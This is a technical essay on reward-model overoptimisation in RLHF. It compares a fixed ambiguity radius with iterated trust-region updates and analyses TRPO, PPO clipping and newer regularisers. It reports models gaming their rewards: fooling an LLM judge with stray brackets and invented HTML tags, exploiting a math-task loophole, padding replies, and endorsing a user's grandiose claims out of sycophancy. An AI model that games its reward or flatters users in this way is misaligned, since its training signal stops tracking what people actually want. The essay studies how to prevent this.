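# Trust regions and repeated re-estimation as alternatives to a fixed ambiguity radius

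## The fixed ambiguity radius and the step-by-step loop proposed in its place

Engineers often cannot write down the true objective, meaning what they want a machine-learning system to do well, so they train the system to raise a proxy, a substitute score they can compute. The system being trained is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution over outputs, such as a chat model's possible replies to a prompt. A strong optimiser tends to find exploits, which are outputs that the proxy scores far above their true value, and it finds more of them as the policy moves away from the data the proxy was trained on. In overoptimisation, the proxy score keeps rising as a result while the true objective stalls or falls.

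Distributionally robust optimisation guards against this with an ambiguity radius, a number the designer fixes in advance to set how large a shift from the original data the system must withstand. A second approach limits each update to a small step, collects fresh data from the updated policy, refits the proxy and repeats, without fixing the total shift in advance.

### A chat model trained against a reward model

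The familiar case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of its replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that the reward model scores its replies higher. Under the usual (Bradley–Terry) model, the predicted chance that one reply beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A reply that scores 2 points higher has a predicted chance of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, of being preferred.

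*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses reply length to explain how the problem starts. If the longer reply was nearly always the better one in the pairs people compared, the reward model learns that longer is always better. The optimiser then makes replies longer than any in the comparison data, and the score keeps rising although readers gain nothing from the extra words. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Lambert lists related failures, including stock phrases, hedging and flattery. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it endorsed a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

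### How far a policy has moved

Both remedies need a measure of how far one policy lies from another, and both usually take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy P and an old one Q,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which natural logarithms give in units of nats. In practice one draws replies from P and averages log P(y) − log Q(y). The value is zero when the two policies coincide and infinite when P produces something that Q never would. The order matters, since KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ.

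If a chat model writes a long reply half the time, and training raises that to 60%, the policy has moved 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 ≈ 0.02 nats. For comparison, best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues compute its distance from the original policy as log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2, about 2 for best-of-19, and about 10 for best-of-60,000, the largest they tried.

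Their experiment needed a true objective that was cheap to query, so they let a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away. The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the curves fitted

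$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

α reflects the early gain, and β reflects the damage that accumulates with distance. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell, but it still peaked.

### Doing well against every distribution within a radius

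The robust answer comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the general problem as

$$\inf_{x}\ \sup_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(x,Z)],$$

where x is the decision, Z is something uncertain, and ℓ is the loss. The decision-maker does not trust any one distribution for Z and picks the x that does best under the worst member of a whole family 𝒫, the ambiguity set. They trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Later work put the ambiguity set around a reference distribution, typically the observed data:

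$$\mathcal{P}=\{\mathbb{P}:\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})\le\rho\}.$$

The number ρ is the ambiguity radius. At ρ = 0, the set contains only the reference distribution, and the problem becomes ordinary optimisation.

Searching over infinitely many distributions sounds hopeless, but with KL the search collapses to one variable. For any distribution Q in the set and any η > 0, a classical inequality gives η·E_Q[L] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(ηL)]. Dividing by η and using KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ yields

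$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\ \le\ \frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\eta L}\big]+\frac{\rho}{\eta},$$

and the best choice of η makes the bound exact. The worst distribution is then the reference distribution with each outcome reweighted by exp(ηL), so that high-loss outcomes count for more.

RLHF researchers have adopted this method. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies it first to the reward model and then to policy optimisation. To train the reward model, an algorithm finds the worst-case weights within distance ρ for each small batch of comparisons, then takes a training step on the reweighted batch. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies the same exponential reweighting to spans of text during reinforcement learning, again with ρ as an input. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*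 (2025), the centre of the ambiguity set changes with the training step, but the radius is still a given constant.

### What a radius buys

How much protection does a radius of a given size provide? Let e(y) be the proxy's error on output y, that is, its score minus the true value, and suppose the error never exceeds B in either direction. If the policy moves from Q to P, the average error changes by

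$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_P[e]-\mathbb{E}_Q[e]\Big|=\Big|\sum_y\big(P(y)-Q(y)\big)e(y)\Big|\le B\sum_y|P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

The last sum runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no output in common. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, says that it is at most √(2·KL(P‖Q)). So a move of ρ nats changes the average error by at most

$$B\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

The toy case shows that the bound is tight at short distances. Suppose the proxy overrates long replies by B and underrates short ones by B. The errors cancel when half the replies are long. When 60% are long, the average error is 0.6B − 0.4B = 0.2B, which matches the formula's B√0.04 = 0.2B. A shift of only ten percentage points therefore produces a fifth of the largest possible error.

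| Change to the policy | KL (nats) | Largest change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Long replies from 50% to 60% | 0.02 | 0.2B |
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 0.62B |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 1.13B |
| Best-of-19 | 2.0 | 2B |

The last row guarantees nothing, because any average of errors lies between −B and B and so cannot change by more than 2B under any policy. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a slightly tighter bound at large divergences. *On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossover at 1.594 nats. At 2 nats the inequality gives 1.86B instead of 2B, which is still close to no guarantee, and at 10 nats it gives almost 2B.

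### Why no single radius suits an optimiser

The true score is the proxy score minus the error, so a move of ρ nats is guaranteed to improve the true objective only if the proxy gain exceeds B√(2ρ). A small radius keeps that threshold low, but it also limits the proxy gain. By the same inequality, if proxy scores lie between −M and M, a move of ρ nats cannot raise the average score by more than M√(2ρ). At ρ = 0.02 this limit is 0.2M, and the radius excludes even best-of-2, which is about ten times as far from the original model. A radius of 2 nats allows much more improvement but no longer guarantees any. Policies in RLHF experiments move much further than that. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares methods at 50 to 200 nats from the original model, and the gold score of its single-round baseline fell below zero beyond roughly 200 nats.

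Tuning the radius more finely does not help much, because a smaller radius limits the gain as well as the harm. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores are roughly linear in the square root of KL, and the error bound grows the same way, so halving the step halves both gain and harm. The ratio of gain to harm improves only if the errors become smaller in the region where the policy is heading.

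This use of the radius also differs from the original one, in which the uncertain distribution does not depend on the decision. Scarf's newsvendor does not change the demand for newspapers by ordering more of them, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that the radius can decay to zero as historical data accumulate. Here the distribution in question is the policy itself, which optimisation changes. Ten times as many labelled replies from the original model would make the proxy more accurate on similar replies, but would not stop the optimiser from moving away from them.

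The optimiser even shifts the policy in much the direction that the worst case requires. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes the usual RLHF problem as maximising the estimated reward under a KL constraint to the initial policy. The closed-form solution is the initial policy with each output reweighted by exp(proxy/λ), where λ sets how tightly the constraint binds. The proxy is the true value plus an error, so the reweighting favours outputs whose reward is overestimated as well as outputs that are good. Robust optimisation has a reputation for pessimism because real conditions are rarely adversarial, but here the optimiser itself produces part of the adversarial shift.

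One might object that B, the largest error anywhere, is too harsh a yardstick. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, replace it with the root-mean-square error on the reward model's own training data, multiplied by a coverage coefficient:

$$C=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_{\text{policy}}\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})},$$

where χ² is another measure of divergence, one that punishes outputs that are common now and were rare in training. A proxy that fits its data well earns a tighter guarantee at short range. The coefficient grows quickly, though. Jensen's inequality implies that C is at least exp(KL/2). Take a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on rewards between 0 and 1. By 2 nats the bound is at least 0.27, and by 4.6 nats it is at least 1, the largest error possible.

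Tang and colleagues also show that the coefficient is at most the product of a factor for changed prompts and a factor for the changed policy. This suggests that a designer can reasonably set a fixed radius for changes in prompts, since users' questions will change over time whatever the optimiser does. The policy factor is the one that grows too large, and fresh data from the current policy brings it back towards 1.

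### The loop

The alternative therefore gives up the single total and attacks the error along the way.

```
Given: policy π₀, labelled outputs of π₀, step limit δ
1. Fit the proxy R to the labelled outputs. Set anchor A = π₀.
2. Optimise: find the policy π with the highest average R,
   subject to KL(π ‖ A) ≤ δ.
3. Sample: draw fresh outputs from π.
4. Label: have people judge the fresh outputs
   (in simulations, query the gold reward model).
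5. Re-fit: train R again with the new labels,
   aiming at accuracy on the outputs of π.
6. Move the anchor: set A = π.
7. Stop, or go back to step 2.
```

A round is one pass from step 2 to step 6. The policies within δ of the anchor form the trust region. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy-improvement theorem guarantees progress for a single step under suitable conditions. With δ = 0.02, a step can shift the average error by at most 0.2B. If re-fitting makes the proxy accurate on the new outputs, the next step starts from a smaller error, and the policy can keep improving while staying in the range where the bound is informative.

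RLHF practitioners run a looser version of this loop. In the iterated RLHF that Wolf and colleagues study, each round samples pairs of replies from the latest policy, labels them, trains a new reward model and optimises the policy against it. A KL penalty replaces the hard limit in step 2. Its weight is 0.0001 per nat, so a policy 100 nats from its reference loses only 0.01 points of reward. That will do little to stop an optimiser from using an exploit that adds a full point.

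### Two anchors

Step 6 chooses the anchor, the policy from which the KL limit is measured. With a moving anchor, the constraint is KL(π_k‖π_{k−1}) ≤ δ, where k counts rounds, and it limits how much the policy changes in each round. With a fixed anchor, the constraint is KL(π_k‖π₀) ≤ ρ, and it limits how far the policy can ever get from the original. Only the fixed anchor caps cumulative shift. Many small steps in one direction can add up to a large shift, and because KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the total divergence can exceed the sum of the divergences at each step. The fixed anchor brings back the dilemma over choosing ρ, but the dilemma is less severe because the proxy now improves inside the ball.

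Practitioners mix the two. Lambert notes that the reference model in an RLHF penalty is most often the original instruction-tuned model, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement-learning run. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Gao and colleagues used, already implicitly penalises moving away from a recent policy. This slows drift from the original policy but does not cap it. When they added an explicit penalty for moving away from the original policy, it acted like early stopping, in that training settled sooner but the gold score at a given distance was no better. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

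Restarting is a separate choice from anchoring. Wolf and colleagues tried starting each round from the original model and from the latest policy. The runs that restarted from the original model were more robust. Those that continued from the latest policy began each round already far from the original model, because the distance compounded across rounds. But if the penalty is weak, restarting changes only the starting point, and the policy may move just as far within the round.

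Wolf and colleagues ask whether iterated RLHF resolves overoptimisation, merely postpones it, or repeats it in new forms. Ten steps of 0.02 nats, each allowing an error shift of 0.2B, can together allow a shift of 2B. A single jump of 2 nats has the same bound, which guarantees nothing. The loop does better than the jump only to the extent that each re-fit removes the error the previous step let in. If the re-fits miss an exploit, the small steps still lead the policy to it gradually.

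## Bounding a single policy update

Reinforcement-learning researchers first limited the size of each policy update to solve a problem that arises even when the reward is correct. The best-known theorem behind the step limit δ addresses that problem and does not account for errors in the reward.

### Why a step can fail when the reward is right

A reinforcement-learning policy π usually acts many times in a row. In each state s it picks an action a, collects a reward and moves to a new state. Its return J(π) is the expected sum of those rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The advantage A_π(s,a) is the extra return from taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π from the start. It averages to zero over π's own choices in every state.

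Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact identity that they take from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For a current policy π and a candidate π̃,

$$J(\tilde\pi)=J(\pi)+\sum_s d_{\tilde\pi}(s)\sum_a\tilde\pi(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

Here d counts how often a policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. Nobody knows the counts for π̃ before running it. The way out is a surrogate return L, which uses the new policy's action probabilities but the old policy's visits:

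$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi)=J(\pi)+\sum_s d_{\pi}(s)\sum_a\tilde\pi(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

For a tiny change of policy, L and J agree to first order, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J. This does not determine how small the step must be. Suppose a walking robot does better when it leans slightly forward. The surrogate L favours leaning further, but it gives no weight to the postures that a long lean produces and the old gait never reached. *Safe Policy Iteration* states that the old policy's values predict another policy's performance well when the two visit similar states, and that similar policies visit similar states.

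### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, finds the policy π′ that maximises the surrogate and then moves only a fraction w of the way towards it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)=(1-w)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)+w\,\pi'(a|s).$$

In each state the system follows the old policy with probability 1 − w and the new one with probability w. Schulman and colleagues give the guarantee in a slightly weakened form:

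$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{2\varepsilon'\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,w^2,$$

where ε′ is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in any state. The surrogate gain grows in proportion to w and the penalty in proportion to w², so some positive w always guarantees an improvement if π′ has any surrogate gain at all.

The w that maximizes the guaranteed improvement can be very small. With γ = 0.99 and ε′ = 1, the penalty is 19,800w². If π′ gains 0.1 per step on average, moving all the way to π′ would raise the surrogate by 0.1 × 100 = 10, and moving a fraction w of the way raises it by 10w. The guaranteed improvement, 10w − 19,800w², peaks at about 0.0013 when w is near 0.00025.

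Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks. Each update adds another policy, so an exact mixture can contain 101 networks after a hundred updates. Schulman and colleagues call this policy class unwieldy and restrictive in practice. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still has no version for approximate value functions that keeps the per-step guarantee.

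### The trust-region theorem and its constant

The 2015 theorem drops the mixture and applies to any pair of policies:

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ L_\pi(\tilde\pi)-C\,\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

J is π̃'s true return, and L is the surrogate computed from π's data. The KL divergence compares the two policies' action probabilities in a single state, with the old policy as the first argument, and the maximum is over all states. ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. This C is not the coverage coefficient from the previous section.

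The proof couples the random choices of the two policies so that in each state they pick different actions with only a small probability p. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first time they disagree. Its error comes from later disagreements, when the policies may already be in different states, and the chance of two disagreements scales with p². Since p² is at most the KL divergence, a KL penalty bounds the error. When π̃ = π, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals J(π), so maximising the right-hand side gives a policy with a return at least as high as that of π.

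With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C = 4 × 0.99/0.01² = 39,600, so the penalty for a KL step of 0.01 is 396. Pinsker's inequality limits the surrogate's gain to √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14 in each state, or about 14 over the whole discounted run, which is too small to offset the penalty.

| γ | C (with ε = 1) | Penalty for a KL step of 0.01 | Largest surrogate gain from that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 39,600 | 396 | 14.1 |
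| 0.9 | 360 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

At γ = 0.99 the gain can exceed the penalty only for steps below about 0.000013 nats. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for a family of divergences and uses a sharper version of Pinsker's inequality, which halves C in the KL case. The penalty for the step of 0.01 is then 198, still far more than the step can gain.

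### Why the cap is set by hand

Schulman and colleagues conclude that the theoretical C makes steps too small to be practical, and they found it hard to choose a smaller penalty weight that works reliably. Their algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate subject to KL ≤ δ. The limit applies to the average KL over visited states, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. All their robot experiments used δ = 0.01, nearly 800 times the largest step that the theorem could justify in the example above. Classical trust-region optimisers resize δ by comparing predicted with actual gains, whereas TRPO keeps it fixed.

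The case for the cap is empirical. TRPO solved all the simulated robot tasks, which included swimming, hopping and walking. A similar method with a fixed penalty weight instead of the cap did well on the two easier problems but never learned to hop or walk forwards. The maximum-KL version was tractable only on a pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average-KL version. In all of these tasks the simulator computed the reward exactly (forward speed minus joint effort, for the swimmer), so the experiments did not test what happens when the reward is wrong.

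Achiam (2016) proves in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* that a TRPO step, which uses the averaged cap, lowers the return by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)². With the same values as before, this bound is 1,400. But the identity at the start of this section already limits the loss to ε/(1 − γ) = 100, so at this horizon the guarantee adds nothing unless δ is below about 0.00005.

### A single reply has no future states

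The case is simpler for a chat model that answers a single prompt, where the prompt is the state and the whole reply is one action. Nothing follows the reply, so γ = 0 and C = 0. The policy does not choose its prompts, so the old and new policies have identical visit counts and the surrogate equals the return exactly. By the theorem, an update of 100 nats is therefore as safe as one of 0.01 nats.

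That is true if the reward is correct and its average is known exactly. Even with a correct reward, a limit can still be useful, because training estimates the average from a few sampled replies, and the estimate is poor for policies far from the one that produced them. But J in the theorem is the return under whatever reward the optimiser receives, which in RLHF is the proxy score. If the reward model overrates long replies, J rises as replies get longer, and the theorem still holds even though readers gain nothing.

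One can instead treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The state then changes within a reply, because every token alters the text that the next one continues. The bound therefore needs a penalty again, for changes in how often the policy visits each partly written reply, but this penalty still doesn't cover the reward model's errors. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for whole replies with a constant that depends only on the range of the reward. That bound is valid, but for whole replies it also holds with a constant of zero.

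The missing term appears in another of Achiam's results, which he derived for estimated advantages. If the estimate in a state is wrong by at most c, the penalty in that state becomes

$$2\Big(c+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde\pi,\pi),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Set γ = 0 and 2c·TV remains. By Pinsker's inequality this is at most c√(2·KL), which is the error-shift inequality of the previous section with c in place of B. Achiam had learned value functions in mind, but the algebra is the same if the error comes from a reward model.

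For a single reply, a cap on KL guards against proxy error only through the error-shift inequality. TRPO's usual step of 0.01 nats can shift the average error by up to 0.14B. Achiam notes that a good estimator permits larger steps, while a poor one allows little progress. In the loop, re-fitting has to make c small.

### Clipping is not a trust region

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) dates from 2017 and avoids TRPO's constrained optimisation, which is expensive for large networks. It works with the ratio r = π̃(a|s)/π(a|s), the factor by which the new policy has changed the probability of a sampled action, and maximises the average of

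$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-h,\,1+h)\,A\big).$$

The clip function moves the probability ratio r to the nearest end of the interval [1 − h, 1 + h] if r lies outside it, and h is commonly 0.2. If an action has an advantage of 2, raising its probability by 10% gives an objective of 2.2, raising it by 20% gives 2.4, and any larger increase also gives 2.4. Beyond 20%, the sample's gradient is zero, so it no longer contributes to the update. An action with an advantage of −2 stops contributing once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

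Clipping thus removes the incentive to move a ratio outside the range, but doesn't stop it from moving there. All the samples share one set of network weights, so an update made for other samples can carry a clipped ratio further out, and nothing pulls it back. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all of its benchmark tasks, against a nominal limit of 1.2. It also derives the condition under which a gradient step pushes an already clipped sample further outside the range. Across a million samples, that condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

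Even keeping the ratio in range does not limit the KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues prove for any choice among three or more actions. For instance, suppose the old policy gives three actions probability 1/3 each, and the new one gives them 1/3, 2/3 and 0. If the first action was sampled, its ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Yet KL(old‖new), the divergence that TRPO caps, is infinite, because the new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old one took a third of the time.

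Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, agree that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, but they cite separate theoretical work that gives it improvement guarantees. They also found that rescaling PPO's whole update by a factor other than 1 improved performance by 5–10% on two of three suites of control tasks, with 64 random seeds per task, and made no improvement on the third.

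Cai and colleagues explain that clipping |r − 1| limits a one-sample estimate of the total variation distance, which is half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions. This estimate is very noisy. They weight each ratio by the token's old probability, so that a large relative change to a very rare token counts for little, and they replace total variation with KL. On eight competition-level mathematics and coding benchmarks, this raised average scores over the standard clipped method by 50% in mathematics and 14% in coding.

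Much of RLHF relies on PPO's clip, but a clip width of 0.2 does not correspond to any particular KL bound δ, so finding out how far a round moved the policy requires measuring the KL divergence on sampled replies.

### Clip limits that depend on the sample

Several papers from 2026 redesign the limit for language models. Most start from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to each prompt and sets each reply's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. GRPO inherits PPO's fixed clip.

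Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR* (short for elastic trust regions), argue that one width for all samples wastes good signals. They widen or narrow the clip according to the advantage A and the share p of correct replies in the group:

$$h_t=0.2+0.1\tanh(A)+0.1\cdot4p(1-p).$$

When half the replies in a group are correct, the token probabilities of a reply with a large advantage can rise by up to about 40% before the elastic clip acts. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the elastic clip raised average accuracy on the AMC23 competition problems from 71.3% under GRPO to 79.0%, and on the harder AIME 2025 from 22.8% to 25.4%. Part of the gain came from simply loosening the clip, since a uniform width of 0.28 reached 73.4% on AMC23 and 23.1% on AIME 2025. With a different base model, the uniform width beat the elastic one on AIME 2025, by 16.8% to 14.1%.

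Jia and colleagues set the upper clip limit according to how rare correct replies are. In a group of eight, a single correct reply gets the widest limit, and the limit is narrowest when all eight are correct. On a small distilled reasoning model, this raised AIME 2024 accuracy to 44.0%, from 41.3% with a method that clips every reply alike.

Both papers used an automatic check of the answer as the training reward and reported accuracy on held-out problems. Neither tested a proxy that could diverge from the true objective. With a learned reward model, the same rules could do harm. A reply that exploits the reward model has a high proxy score by definition, so its advantage is large, and it is probably rare in its group when it first appears. Elastic clipping would therefore allow the largest increase in that reply's probability.

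### Penalising steep rewards

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm, ‖∇J‖², from the proxy score instead of limiting distance. The gradient is taken with respect to the policy's weights, so the penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the average proxy score.

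The argument for flatness assumes that the true reward changes gradually, so that similar replies have similar worth. If the proxy reward model scores two near-identical replies very differently, it must then be wrong about at least one. Ackermann and colleagues prove that if a policy often produces such pairs, the reward model's error must be at least a certain size, and that flat maxima make the pairs rarer. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text does not have, so evidence that the result holds for language models has to come from experiments.

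Their most telling test used grade-school math problems from GSM8K. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge model, given the correct answer, scored each solution from 1 to 5. This score was the training reward, and an exact check of the answers measured the true objective. For comparison, they also trained with the exact check as part of the reward.

| Test accuracy after training | 0.5B model, judge as reward | 1.5B model, judge as reward | 1.5B model, exact check as reward |
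|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Models fooled the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and beat the KL penalty by 12 points, but it fell 8 points short of training on the exact check.

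They also tested the penalty on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano both supplying the preference labels and judging the results. The penalty won more comparisons than a KL penalty at all three model sizes, for example 59.2% against 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model. This is weaker evidence about the true objective because the evaluation shares any blind spots of the labelling model.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the penalty's main weakness, which is that it may favour maxima that are flat but wrong. They did not encounter any, but a reward model that has learned to reward length, for example, may score a whole range of long replies too highly, with no spike for the penalty to detect.

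### Restricting the direction of an update

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit where an update may point. They first train the model for a few steps on clean, supervised examples and record how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition splits that change into directions, ordered by size, and the top K directions form a trusted subspace. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient matrix G with

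$$G^{\parallel}=U\Lambda U^{\top}G,$$

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ weights each one by its share of the clean change. Whatever part of the gradient points outside the subspace disappears. The size of the step has no new limit.

The idea came from comparing training runs. In a run without exploits, the main directions of change at steps 20 and 80 had a cosine similarity of around 0.8. In a run that learned an exploit, the similarity was about 0.2 lower on average, and it fell below 0.1 in some layers.

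They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems whose context contained a loophole that earned reward without a genuine solution, and measured true reward with the loophole removed. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps. After two passes through the data, true reward was 0.00 for both ordinary training and training with the gradient-norm penalty, while the projected runs kept a true reward between 0.51 and 0.53. The projected runs peaked at 0.52 to 0.54, barely above the 0.505 that ordinary training reached before it collapsed, so the projection mostly preserved ability that the other methods lost.

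The gradient penalty failed here but succeeded on GSM8K, and neither paper establishes why. The loophole may have been a flat but wrong maximum, since a shortcut that works on every problem need not depend on precise wording. The penalty's strength may also have suited one set-up better than the other.

Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and claim only to delay exploitation. With 5 or 10 trusted directions, the model did not exploit the reward for about 200 steps. If their batch size counts replies, two passes through the data take roughly 190 steps, so the favourable figures for those runs fall just within that period. With a single direction, the proxy reward had not saturated after 400 steps, but the model had less freedom to learn. The method also needs clean examples to define the subspace. The researchers report early positive results from re-estimating the trusted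 directions during training, which would also give the constraint a moving reference.

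## What many bounded updates add up to when the proxy is never re-fitted

Suppose a team runs the loop with its moving anchor but skips the sampling, labelling and re-fitting. Each round then maximises the same proxy, starting from the latest policy and staying within δ of it. For idealised policies, these rounds produce the same policy as a single larger step against that proxy.

### Distance

Take a policy whose output is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training can shift the mean but not the spread. The KL divergence between two such policies is

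$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

so a cap of δ lets the mean move by σ√(2δ). For TRPO's usual δ of 0.01 that is 0.14σ. If the proxy rewards larger numbers, every round uses its full allowance in the same direction. After k rounds the mean has moved k times as far, and because the divergence depends on the square of the movement,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0)=k^2\delta.$$

A hundred steps of 0.01 nats end 100 nats from the original policy, although the caps sum to only 1 nat.

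The total is 1 nat if the output has many independent components and each round shifts a different one, because the squared movements add. Real training falls between this case and one where every step points the same way. If any two steps have a cosine similarity of c, the total is kδ(1 + (k − 1)c), so a similarity of 0.1 turns the hundred steps into 10.9 nats. An unchanged proxy tends to keep the steps aligned. If it gives longer replies too much credit, it does so in round 50 just as it did in round 1, while the sampling noise changes direction with each update and largely cancels.

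The error bound from the first section grows as updates accumulate. If the updates are aligned, each one of 0.01 nats adds 0.14B, so the bound reaches 2B, where it guarantees nothing, by the fifteenth round. If they are independent, reaching 2B would take 200 rounds.

### Penalties

RLHF usually replaces the cap with a penalty of λ per nat. Each fully optimised round then reweights the anchor's outputs by exp(r/λ), the closed form from the first section, where r is the proxy score. With a moving anchor the factors pile up:

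$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\lambda},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\lambda}\propto\pi_0\,e^{2r/\lambda},\qquad\ldots,\qquad \pi_K\propto\pi_0\,e^{Kr/\lambda}.$$

K rounds with penalty λ give the same result as one round from the original policy with penalty λ/K. If the penalty varies between rounds, the values of 1/λ add up. Hard caps follow the same rule, with a λ that depends on how tightly each cap binds.

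In the earlier example, the chat model writes long replies half the time. If the proxy scores long replies 1 point higher and λ is 2.5, one round multiplies the odds of a long reply by e^0.4, about 1.5, which brings long replies to 60%. Ten rounds multiply the odds by e^4, about 55, and bring long replies to 98%, the same share as a single round with λ = 0.25. With the same errors of B in either direction as before, the proxy's average error grows from 0.2B after one round to 0.96B after ten.

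The ten rounds move the policy only 0.6 nats in total, far less than the k² rule would give, because a policy that starts evenly split between two kinds of reply can move at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Its behaviour can therefore change almost completely even when the total divergence is modest.

With a fixed anchor, every round would have the same solution, π₀·exp(r/λ), so the model would stay at 60% long replies however often the team re-ran the optimiser.

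### Repeated best-of-n

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out that best-of-N sampling from a best-of-N policy equals best-of-N² sampling from the original. If we draw 1,024 replies from the original model, pair them off, keep the higher-scoring reply of each pair, and repeat with the winners as in a knockout tournament, the one reply left after ten rounds is the highest-scoring of the 1,024. In general, M rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^M.

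The earlier formula for the distance, log n − (n−1)/n, comes from the ranks of the replies. Let v be the share of the original model's replies that score below a given reply. Best-of-n makes a reply at rank v more likely by a factor of n·v^(n−1), so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\log\!\big(n v^{n-1}\big)\,dv.$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original, since a model with a finite set of replies may draw the same one twice. By this formula, each round of best-of-2 moves the policy 0.19 nats from the round before. Ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024 and move it about 5.9 nats from the original, three times the sum of the steps. Once the policy produces mostly top-scoring replies, each further round discards about half of what it still produces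 and adds nearly log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the distance from the original.

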